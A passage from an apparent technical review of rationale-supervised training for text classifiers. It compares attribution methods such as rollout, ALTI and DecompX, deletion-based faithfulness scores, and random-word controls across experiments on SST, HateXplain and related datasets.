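| Attention rollout | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Input × gradient | −1.33 | 0 | 1 |

Top-layer attention doesn't reflect the mixing in layer one. Rollout does, but it gives "film" and "!" the same score because it ignores the vectors that the attention weights multiply. Input × gradient detects the influence of "!", and in this linear model its scores add up to the output.

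*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposes ALTI, which takes the vectors into account. ALTI uses the decomposition by Kobayashi and colleagues to split each attention block's output into one vector per input position. A position scores higher the closer its vector is to the whole output. ALTI then multiplies the layers' scores together, as rollout does.

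Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that this multiplication loses information because it reduces each vector to a single number at every layer. DecompX carries a separate vector for each input word through the entire encoder, including the feed-forward networks that rollout and ALTI leave out. It can also continue through the classification head, the small classifier on top of CLS, to calculate how much each word contributes for or against a label. In the toy model, those contributions would equal the input × gradient scores. In a real network, DecompX replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line through the origin and the current point on the function's curve. The contributions still add up to the output, but the way they are divided among the words is approximate.

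There is some reason to trust DecompX more than the others. Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method scored highest in SST snippets, so lower accuracy means the method was better at finding words the model needed. BERT's accuracy averaged 40.8% across masking levels with DecompX's scores, 57.7% with ALTI's and 66.7% with input × gradient's. ALTI and DecompX also did best in similar checks that Ferreira and colleagues ran on their own classifier.

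### The usual training changes one score

In the sentiment experiment described earlier, Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird on SST, with 15 runs per design, and guided the training with top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient. They used ALTI and DecompX, which require more computation, only for inspection. The table gives plausibility as AUC × 100 on SST's development set, with λ = 1 for all three kinds of training.

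| Method used to inspect | Ordinary training | Attention guided | Rollout guided | Input × gradient guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 58.0 |

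Attention supervision more than doubled the plausibility of top-layer attention, which had started below the score of 50 expected from a random ranking. The plausibility of DecompX attributions barely changed, as we would expect if lower layers still carried information from unmarked words into the positions of marked ones.

The 5.5-point rise in ALTI's plausibility is unlikely to be noise, since the spread over runs gives it a standard error of about 1 point. But ALTI can't independently confirm a change in reliance when attention is the guided method, because it uses the last layer's attention weights and its plausibility could rise when only those weights change. When Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the attention loss alone, without any labels, ALTI's plausibility reached 78.2, while that of DecompX with the classification head fell to 52.0.

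Rollout also uses the last layer's attention, yet its score didn't change, possibly because it gives the residual connection a fixed 50% share in every layer. Over the 11 layers below the last one, the path that stays at a word's own position through the residual connections keeps only 0.5¹¹, or 0.05%, of the weight. In rollout's calculation, the positions entering the last layer can then be nearly identical mixtures of the input, so it matters little which ones that layer attends to. If each layer kept 81%, in line with Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements on BERT, the same path would keep about 10%. Rollout's unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that nothing else changed, and the DecompX result is more informative.

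An AUC can also stay the same when the ranking of words changes. To check for this, Ferreira and colleagues compared the rankings that the same attribution method gave for an ordinary model and a supervised one. They also compared pairs of ordinary models from different runs to measure how much rankings vary between runs. With attention supervision, only the rankings from top-layer attention clearly changed.

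They conclude that supervision affected only the top layer, which is slightly too strong because the AUC of attention in the layer just below also rose, from 37 to 45. DecompX scores hardly changed at any reported depth.

Guiding rollout or input × gradient hardly improved the guided scores themselves. Training on the rollout loss alone reduced it to 0.032, but after joint training it was still 0.064. Ferreira and colleagues chose settings by classification loss, which favours models that make little progress on a difficult second objective. Raising λ far enough lowered the explanation loss but also raised the classification loss, more steeply with rollout than with attention.

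### Forcing the explanation loss down

To see what happens when a model has to match the marks, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a constraint:

minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

They first trained on the explanation loss alone to find how low it could go, and set b close to that value. Training programs can handle such a constraint by minimising

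classification loss + μ × (explanation loss − b)

while adjusting μ as they go. If the explanation loss is above b, μ rises and the penalty gets stronger. If it is below b, μ falls, though never below zero. Unlike a fixed λ, μ keeps growing until the model complies. They kept only models whose explanation loss on the development set was less than 1.1 times the bound.

| Method used to inspect | Ordinary training | Attention constrained | Rollout constrained | Input × gradient constrained |
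|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 57.6 | 76.9 | 61.3 |

Constrained attention is the clearest case of a model reducing the loss without changing what it relies on. Top-layer attention came within 1.4 points of the AUC that models reached with no classification task, but F1 on SST stayed the same and the plausibility of DecompX's attributions fell slightly.

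Constraining rollout moved every method. The reason is visible in its gradient. Write R⁽ᴸ⁾ for rollout through layer L. Because R⁽ᴸ⁾ = Â⁽ᴸ⁾R⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾, a change in any parameter θ gives

∂R⁽ᴸ⁾/∂θ = (∂Â⁽ᴸ⁾/∂θ) R⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + Â⁽ᴸ⁾ (∂R⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾/∂θ)

The second term acts on the attention weights in every lower layer. Without that term, a loss on top-layer attention can still change lower layers through the vectors they produce, but it doesn't penalise them for mixing in unmarked words. After the fifth of BigBird's 12 layers, the plausibility of DecompX's attributions was 79 with constrained rollout and 37 with either ordinary training or constrained attention.

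The input × gradient results are less consistent. Scores rose for all the other methods, though by only 2.8 points for DecompX with the classification head. Training was also unstable. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the team trained extra models to get 15 usable ones, and the averages cover only the successful runs.

The effects partly carried over to unfamiliar text. Ferreira and colleagues prepared rationales for 50 short Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's suggested marks. On these reviews, constrained rollout raised DecompX's plausibility from 60.3 to 67.9, about a third of its gain on SST. Ordinary attention supervision raised attention's plausibility from 51.9 to 69.7 and lowered DecompX's to 59.3. ALTI and DecompX needed too much time or memory for the long film reviews.

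### More plausible models were not more accurate

The table gives macro F1 × 100, with the standard deviation over runs in brackets for the film reviews, where it was generally largest.

| Training | SST test | Film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 (4.4) | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 94.3 | 93.1 (2.4) | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.1 | 92.7 (2.7) | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
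| Input × gradient, joint | 94.1 | 91.1 (3.4) | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 (4.8) | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 (2.7) | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 (15.1) | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Constrained attention showed none of the gain on film reviews that joint attention did, although it should have gained at least as much if closer agreement with the marks caused the improvement. Joint training with rollout gained 1.7 points on film reviews, while its guided plausibility rose by less than one point. Both results fit the earlier suggestion of general stabilisation better than increased reliance on the marked words. However, these differences are small, and the 2.1-point gain with joint attention has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

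With constrained attention, average out-of-distribution F1 was lower than with ordinary training on three of the four datasets and only 0.1 points higher on Yelp, although the paper's summary describes the method as improving it.

Constrained rollout matters most here because DecompX suggests that models trained this way did rely more on marked words. Their F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST and from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDB. Ferreira and colleagues describe this as a disconnect between reliance on plausible words and robustness, which is fair if robustness means accuracy on unfamiliar data. But F1 fell more on SST than on any of the unfamiliar datasets, so the gap between SST and IMDB shrank from 3.2 points to 1.9. The models may have depended less on cues specific to SST and still been worse classifiers everywhere. The experiment can't separate the effect of using the marked words from the damage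 done by such a strict constraint.

Plausibility also did not identify the individual runs that generalised best, whether Ferreira and colleagues measured it on SST or on the unfamiliar texts. F1 on SST did not identify them either. The comparison on unfamiliar texts is limited. It used input × gradient, because that method could handle the long film reviews, and each of the 50 Yelp reviews accounts for 2 points of accuracy.

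### How far agreement between methods can be trusted

No attribution method gives the true answer, and it is normal for two of them to disagree. In a small BERT-like model trained on SST without attention supervision, Abnar and Zuidema found a rank correlation of only 0.13 between rollout and input gradients. The informative comparison is therefore between the same method's scores before and after training, which is the comparison Ferreira and colleagues made.

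Each method also has its own limits. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats its output as a description of attention patterns, not of how the hidden vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, in image models, rollout gives the same scores whichever label the model prefers. A word could dominate the CLS vector but have little effect on the choice between positive and negative. DecompX with the classification head covers the step from that vector to the label, which may be why it rose less than plain DecompX when rollout was constrained.

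Methods that share components can also make the same errors. Rollout and ALTI multiply layers in the same way, and ALTI and DecompX start from the same decomposition of the attention block. So ALTI's rise to 87.9 after training on rollout adds little evidence that reliance changed. The 17-point rise in input × gradient is better evidence, since that method doesn't use attention weights as scores or decompose the attention block. DecompX adds evidence about the feed-forward networks.

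The following conclusions seem reasonable for different outcomes of the test.

| What rises after training | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the guided method, with accuracy unchanged | The model probably met the loss without relying more on the marked words |
| The guided method and one that shares its parts | Little, until a more independent method rises too |
| The guided method and several dissimilar ones | Reliance on the marked words probably increased |
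| Nothing, including the guided method | Training didn't enforce the marks, so closer agreement with them can't explain a gain in accuracy |

The first conclusion would be weak if the non-guided attribution methods could not detect changes. But with constrained rollout, their attributions changed a great deal on the same encoder and texts, so they can detect at least some changes. They could still miss a smaller or different kind of change.

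A model can score high on several attribution methods and still use the right words badly. When Ferreira and colleagues trained models on the rollout loss without labels, DecompX's plausibility reached 83.3, higher than in the constrained classifiers. The models trained without labels had learned to build their output from the marked words but had not been trained to predict the label from them.

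All of these results come from one encoder and one task, with rationales derived from ratings of phrases. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because the problem lies in the training method. They are right that any network with several mixing layers can satisfy a local loss, but how often training does this could still depend on the task. In natural language inference, for example, Stacey and colleagues saw attention shift substantially towards the premise in the layer below the one they supervised, although nobody has inspected those models with DecompX or ALTI. Herrewijnen and colleagues used another non-guided method, SHAP, in their experiments with randomly chosen words.

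## What does deleting words show about reliance?

Deleting a word and running the classifier again tests reliance more directly than an attribution score does, and many papers on rationale training report scores based on deletion. But the deleted words usually differ between the model trained with rationales and the one trained without them, so these scores can improve even if training changed only the explanation. To find out whether reliance changed, researchers need to delete the same words for both models, which they have rarely done.

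### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues define two deletion scores in the ERASER benchmark:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of words the explanation highlights, and m is the probability of the label the model predicted for the full text. If the highlighted words matter, deleting them should lower that probability a lot, so higher comprehensiveness is better. Keeping only those words should barely lower it, so lower sufficiency is better. Negative sufficiency means the model gives that label a higher probability with the highlighted words alone than with the full text.

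Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "the plot is dull and lifeless", 0.40 for "the plot is and" and 0.90 for "dull lifeless". If the explanation highlights "dull" and "lifeless", its comprehensiveness is 0.55 and its sufficiency is 0.05.

Attention and gradients score every word, so a researcher has to decide how many words to delete. DeYoung's team delete as many top-scoring words as annotators mark on average in the dataset. They also test deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and they call the average of these results the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

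DeYoung and colleagues also compute average comprehensiveness and sufficiency for randomly ordered words as a baseline. In a BERT-based film review classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.129 with attention, 0.187 with LIME and 0.058 with random words, so the random baseline was nearly half of attention's score. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.583 with attention and 0.487 with random words, so the model lost more confidence when given only the words with the highest attention than when given only random words. DeYoung and colleagues present both scores as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

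### Deleting the same words from both models

Suppose an ordinary model and one trained on rationales respond in the same way when someone deletes "dull" and "lifeless", but their explanations highlight different words.

| | Ordinary model | Trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "the", "plot" | "dull", "lifeless" |
| Probability with the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the highlighted words | 0.90 | 0.40 |
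| Comprehensiveness | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Without "dull" and "lifeless" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is eleven times higher after training, yet both models rely on the marked words to the same degree. The lower score for the ordinary model correctly reflects its less faithful highlights, but we can't use the difference in scores to determine whether training changed how the model makes decisions.

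We can separate the two effects. Let T(W) be the fall in the trained model's probability when we delete the words W, and O(W) the fall in the ordinary model's. Let A be the words that the trained model's explanation highlights, and B the words that the ordinary model's explanation highlights. Then

T(A) − O(B) = [T(A) − O(A)] + [O(A) − O(B)]

The first bracket compares two models on the same words, so it measures a change in the model. In the example, it is 0.55 − 0.55 = 0. The second bracket compares two sets of words in the same model, so it measures a change in the highlights. It is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

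A better test deletes the human-marked words R from both models' inputs and computes T(R) − O(R), without using the explanations. Deleting the unmarked words is also useful, because rationale training is supposed to reduce reliance on words like "plot".

Ghaeini and colleagues ran the first half of this test on their convolutional networks, using event triggers and known answers in place of human marks. On all four datasets, the relative falls in true positive rate given earlier were larger after training, but the effect is smaller in the rates themselves.

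| Dataset | Ordinary: before → after deletion | Trained: before → after deletion | Fall in points, ordinary | Fall in points, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (events) | 77.5 → 52.2 | 76.1 → 45.0 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| ERE (events) | 86.6 → 73.2 | 87.3 → 70.6 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| CBT (named entities) | 76.3 → 30.2 | 74.5 → 28.5 | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| CBT (common nouns) | 39.0 → 16.6 | 38.9 → 15.4 | 22.4 | 23.5 |

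On the named entities, deletion lowered both models' scores by the same number of points, and the trained model's relative drop was larger only because it started lower. The event results are better evidence that reliance increased. Ghaeini's team didn't delete other words for comparison, though, so the trained models may simply have become more sensitive to any deletion.

Liu and Avci's template tests of toxicity classifiers are similar, since they gave every model the same sentences with the same identity terms swapped. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) covers part of the test for human rationales by running an ordinary BERT on only the words people marked. Neither of the two best-known experiments with attention supervision on HateXplain reports a comparison on a fixed set of words.

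### The results on HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues trained BERT with and without attention supervision. They then deleted the five tokens with the highest attention scores from each post and, separately, the five with the highest LIME scores. The last row of the table gives results for Supervised Rational Attention, from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is another plausibility score that depends only on how the explanation ranks the words.

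| Model | Words chosen by | Macro F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | attention | 0.674 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Ordinary BERT | LIME | 0.674 | 0.118 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Original supervised BERT | attention | 0.687 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Original supervised BERT | LIME | 0.687 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
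| Supervised Rational Attention | attention | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

In the original experiment, supervision made attention worse on every plausibility and faithfulness score. This is odd because the loss rewards agreement with the marks. It is also hard to reconcile with a separate test by Mathew's team, in which a larger λ improved plausibility and sufficiency but reduced comprehensiveness.

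With LIME, comprehensiveness rose from 0.436 to 0.500. LIME wasn't part of the training loss, so the increase suggests the model came to depend more on the few words LIME ranked highest. But those words matched the human marks slightly less well than before, so it doesn't show that the model relied more on the marked words.

The recurrent network in the same study behaved more as expected. Supervision made its attention match the human marks much more closely, raising AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841. But deleting the words it highlighted had almost the same effect as before, with comprehensiveness moving only from 0.278 to 0.281. Sufficiency got slightly worse, going from 0.001 to 0.039.

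Supervised Rational Attention has about four times the IoU F1 of ordinary BERT, with better sufficiency but slightly lower comprehensiveness. Eilertsen and colleagues claim in their abstract that its explanations are more faithful. The numbers better fit their more cautious description in the results, where they call its comprehensiveness "competitive" and say that the model seems to use both the highlighted words and the wider context.

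Even that comparison is shaky, because Eilertsen's team took the baseline scores from Mathew and colleagues but made their own random split of the data. Both teams used 80% of the posts for training and 10% for testing, but the test posts may differ. The two teams also measured attention differently. Without supervision, the single head that Eilertsen's team used had an IoU F1 of 0.019, compared with 0.130 for the published baseline. That unsupervised model would have been the natural baseline, but Eilertsen's team don't report its comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

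The number of deleted words may differ too. The highlights from Supervised Rational Attention had a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.579, so they appear to have contained only about 62% as many tokens as the human marks (recall divided by precision). If Eilertsen's team deleted these highlights, they probably removed fewer tokens than the five Mathew's team removed. Deleting fewer words usually lowers comprehensiveness, so the comparison may be unfair to Supervised Rational Attention. The way Eilertsen's team selected words may also have helped the method's IoU F1, since ordinary BERT has the higher AUPRC.

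Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, a larger change than the spread between the five runs (a standard deviation of 0.012). But the model could be deciding much as before and only highlighting better words. In HateXplain, the three most common content words in the hate speech rationales appear in 30% of all hateful posts. An ordinary classifier would probably also be confident if it saw only one of those words. Running ordinary BERT on the words the supervised model highlights would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of words.

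On a Portuguese dataset, supervised attention matched human highlights better than LIME did on an ordinary model with the same encoder (IoU F1 of 0.716 against 0.586). But deleting the words it highlighted changed the model's output only about half as much (comprehensiveness of 0.454 against 0.909). The LIME scores come from another paper and cover only a sample of the offensive comments. Still, highlights that agree better with people can have a much smaller effect on the model's output.

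### Why sufficiency can improve when comprehensiveness doesn't

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a model combines its evidence, and not just on how good the explanation is. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with small models whose workings they know exactly. Two of them add up the contributions of four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

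f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

The models f₁ and f₂ both output 1 when every feature is present, and each model's weights explain it perfectly. Deleting the features of f₁ one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its average comprehensiveness is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.90 for f₂. The explanation of f₂ scores higher only because f₂ depends mostly on one feature.

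The other two models combine features with logic. One needs either feature in a pair, and the other needs both:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

For these, Edin and colleagues searched every possible order of deletion. They computed sufficiency by deleting features from least to most important and averaging the falls, so a lower score is still better.

| Model | Best possible comprehensiveness | Best possible sufficiency |
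|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.600 | 0.325 |
| Both features are needed | 0.925 | 0.650 |

If rationale training taught a model that "dull" or "lifeless" alone is enough for a negative label, sufficiency could improve and comprehensiveness could fall without any change in how faithful the explanations are. The scores for Supervised Rational Attention are consistent with this but don't establish that it happened.

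The same problem affects trained language models. Edin and colleagues report that on one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could achieve averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding the exact limits for rescaling requires trying every order of deletion, so for longer texts, a search that keeps only the most promising orders approximates them. Rescaling can change which model seems to have the more faithful explanations, but it doesn't measure a change in reliance. A model whose output barely responds to any word can get the same rescaled score as one whose output depends heavily on a few words.

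Redundancy also limits the fixed-word test, because deleting a word has little effect when another word supports the same prediction. A large effect is therefore stronger evidence that the model relies on a word than a small effect is that it doesn't.

### Training on the marked words alone

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, leave the explanation out of the loss. They run the classifier on the marked words alone and on random words from the same text. For one text with the correct label k, their contrastive rationale loss is

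−ln [exp(g(r)ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(g(sⱼ)ₖ)]

where r is the set of marked words, the sⱼ are r and the random sets, and g(·)ₖ is the model's raw score for label k. Suppose "dull lifeless" has a raw score of 2 for "negative", "plot is" has 1 and "the and" has 0. The loss is

−ln [e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰)] = 0.41

If "plot is" also scored 2, the loss would be 0.76. The model has to respond more strongly to the marked words than to the others, so this loss constrains the output itself, as Zaidan and colleagues' contrast requirement does. But it applies only to short fragments, and a model may treat fragments differently from full texts.

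Resck and colleagues argue that their approach avoids the objection to training for plausibility, because they change the model's decision and never train the explanation method. In most experiments they trained only the final classification layer, so the encoder couldn't learn to hide information about unmarked words.

They gave the classification loss a weight between 0 and 1 and the contrastive loss the remaining weight. For each model and dataset, they used an algorithm to choose a range of weights that traced the trade-off between the two losses, then picked one good compromise by hand. The table shows how the results at that compromise differed from those of ordinary training, with LIME as the explanation method. Their paper reverses the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps the ERASER definition, so a negative change in sufficiency is an improvement.

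| Dataset | Model | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | Word-count model | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
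| Film reviews | Word-count model | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | Word-count model | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, but by less than 2.5 points in eight of them. The largest gain came with a drop of more than 9 points in accuracy. Averages understate the benefit for poor explanations, because about half of the DistilBERT explanations on HateXplain already ranked all the marked words above the others. AUPRC rose by 3.3 points for the remaining explanations. All of these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because each compromise was chosen using test results.

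Resck and colleagues conclude that their method preserves faithfulness, because sufficiency improved by much more than comprehensiveness fell. But sufficiency measures a model's confidence on short sets of highlighted words, and they had trained the models on short sets of marked words. That training could make a model more confident on such fragments without making it rely more on the marked words in full texts. LIME has a related weakness as a check, because it also runs the model on texts with many words hidden.

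They also compared their method with the attention supervision from Mathew and colleagues, using LIME for both. Their method scored one point higher on AUPRC and slightly better on sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for attention supervision, which is a large gap for a method meant to preserve faithfulness. The gap isn't firm evidence against the method, though, because Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven that may have drawn wrong conclusions by comparing such scores across models.

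### When deletion breaks the sentence

Deleting "dull" and "lifeless" leaves "the plot is and", which is unlike the training data. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) points out that when researchers replace inputs with unfamiliar ones, they can't tell whether performance drops because information is missing or because the input looks strange. Two models given the same strange text may also react to it differently, and a model trained on fragments should be less affected.

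One remedy is to replace each removed word with BERT's mask token, which keeps the text's length and the position of every other word. Edin and colleagues do this, following advice from Hase and colleagues (2021). BERT's pretraining on unlabelled text includes masked words, but ordinary classification training doesn't, and a review with half its words masked is still unusual. Training both models on some randomly masked texts would make the comparison fairer.

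Another remedy is to delete the words from the training data and train a new model. DeYoung and colleagues contrast their own scores, which reuse the existing model, with ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that retrains after each round of deletion. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar to the model, but it doesn't test what the original model relied on. If the original relied on "dull", a new model trained without that word might learn to use "plot" and be just as accurate. This would show that the remaining words contain enough information for the task, but not whether the original model used "dull".

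It is hard to tell which deletion score works best, because nobody has a list of the words a model relied on. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compares scores by their diagnosticity, the probability that a score rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. A score with high diagnosticity could still be a poor way to compare two models.

Differences in confidence also make it hard to compare models by how far the probability falls. Suppose training doubles a model's raw scores for every text, which leaves all its predicted labels unchanged. In the earlier example, deleting "dull" and "lifeless" would now lower the probability of "negative" from 0.997 to 0.31, instead of from 0.95 to 0.40. The fall grows from 0.55 to 0.69, although the words' influence relative to each other is the same. Counting how often the predicted label changes avoids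 this problem, as does the true positive rate that Ghaeini and colleagues used.

Researchers can also delete an equal number of unmarked words from the texts given to both models. If rationale training makes a classifier rely more on the marked words, deleting them should change its label more often than it did without that training, but deleting unmarked words should not. If both kinds of deletion change the label more often, the classifier may only have become more sensitive to missing text.

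## Would randomly chosen words work as well as human rationales?

Random words often work as well as human rationales on ordinary test sets. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that supervising attention with random words gave BERT most of the improvement that human rationales gave. Human rationales did clearly better when the team planted a strong spurious correlation in the training texts, but most models still followed the planted cue whenever it was present.

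### What the control tests

A researcher can test whether a gain comes from the marked words or just from the extra loss by training a second model with the same loss but randomly chosen words. For "the plot is dull and lifeless", the target might be "the" and "is". If the second model improves as much as the first, the gain didn't come from people's choice of "dull" and "lifeless".

The two models could reach equal accuracy while relying on different words. Random words are also an imperfect substitute for human rationales. A model can learn that annotators tend to mark opinion words, but no rule predicts a random choice, so the explanation loss stays higher and keeps interfering with training.

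### The precedent in visual question answering

Researchers first ran this control on models that answer questions about images. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two attribution penalties, HINT and SCR. HINT trains the model so that its gradients rank image regions in the same order as human attention maps. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one.

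Both penalties had raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test. A model that learns to answer "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour would do badly if most test bananas were green. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training, once with the human importance scores reversed and once with random scores. The figures are test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

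| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Human, reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a related dataset whose common answers are the same in training and validation, human scores lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties worked by reducing the model's reliance on which answers were common in training. To test this, they replaced the penalty with a loss that trains the model to give every answer a score of zero. With this loss applied to only 1% of the training data and no image annotations, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

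Training on the human scores did affect the gradients. The model's most influential region was more often among the three that people considered most relevant, but this was true of only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

The result doesn't extend to every form of supervision. *VisFIS* (2022) combines data augmentation with direct supervision of feature importance and reports that its accuracy gains disappear when the supervision is random.

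### Random words for BERT

Herrewijnen and colleagues applied the control to text. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on film reviews, SST, HateXplain and the stance comments that Jayaram and Allaway had used, with training sets of 100, 200 and 500 texts as well as the full data. They used five losses: attention mass, KL divergence, mean absolute error, mean squared error and the order loss. For each text, they randomly chose as many words as the human rationale contained, drawing on unmarked words where possible. They averaged every result over three runs.

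The table gives BERT's macro F1 after training on the film reviews. The human and random columns are averages over the five losses, calculated from the published results.

| Training reviews | Film reviews: ordinary | Human | Random | Yelp: ordinary | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
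| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With 500 reviews, random words added 13 points on film reviews, compared with 15 for human rationales, and 21 points on Yelp, compared with 23. These gains are large partly because the ordinary model was unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.16 on film reviews. The gains again seem to come more from preventing bad runs than from better use of evidence, which casts doubt on the earlier reports of out-of-distribution gains that lacked a random-word control.

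Softmax targets also give the marked words in a long review so little weight that the human and random targets for a review of average length differ in only about 10% of their total weight. With squared error, absolute error or KL divergence as the loss, both models were therefore mostly learning to spread their attention evenly.

SST is a harder test of the human marks. Its rationales cover nearly half of each snippet, so a random target drawn from the other words includes most of what the annotators left out. The human and random targets differ in about 44% of their weight for a snippet of average length. Yet when BERT was trained on 200 snippets, its average F1 was 0.78 with either target. When it was trained on all 6,541, its average F1 was 0.91 with human marks and 0.90 with random words.

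Comparisons with ordinary training are less reliable on the smallest datasets. The search for λ also covered the learning rate, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. For ordinary BERT on 100 SST snippets, it selected 10⁻⁷, which is so low that the model would barely have changed during training. Some of the apparent benefit of supervision may come from the search happening to find better settings for the supervised models.

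Human rationales worked better than random words in one hate speech experiment when the model was trained on only 500 HateXplain posts. DeBERTa's average F1 was 0.65 with human rationales, 0.51 with random words and 0.39 with neither. However, the results with random words varied a lot between runs, and the advantage of human rationales didn't carry over to three unseen hate speech datasets. With all 14,102 posts, human rationales and random words both averaged about 0.72 or 0.73, compared with 0.68 with neither.

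Other parts of the published results can't show whether random words work as well as human rationales. BERT's in-distribution table for HateXplain is identical to the SST table. For DeBERTa models trained on SST, human and random words have the same out-of-distribution scores with four of the five losses, even where the in-distribution scores differ, so these are probably copying errors. The stance test set is too small to settle the question, with only 21 comments.

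Herrewijnen and colleagues describe the random-word baseline as unexplored, but Stacey and colleagues had already tried something similar. They shuffled their attention targets, which lowered accuracy instead of raising it. Stacey's team had far more training data, so there was probably little overfitting to prevent. They also rescaled their targets without a softmax, so a wrong target would have pulled attention more strongly towards the wrong words.

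### Does the loss act as noise?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that attention supervision adds noise to training, which makes overfitting harder. They tested this by shuffling the labels of the training texts, so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising them. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The models trained with attention supervision didn't overfit, and their loss curves looked much the same whether the supervision used human rationales or random words.

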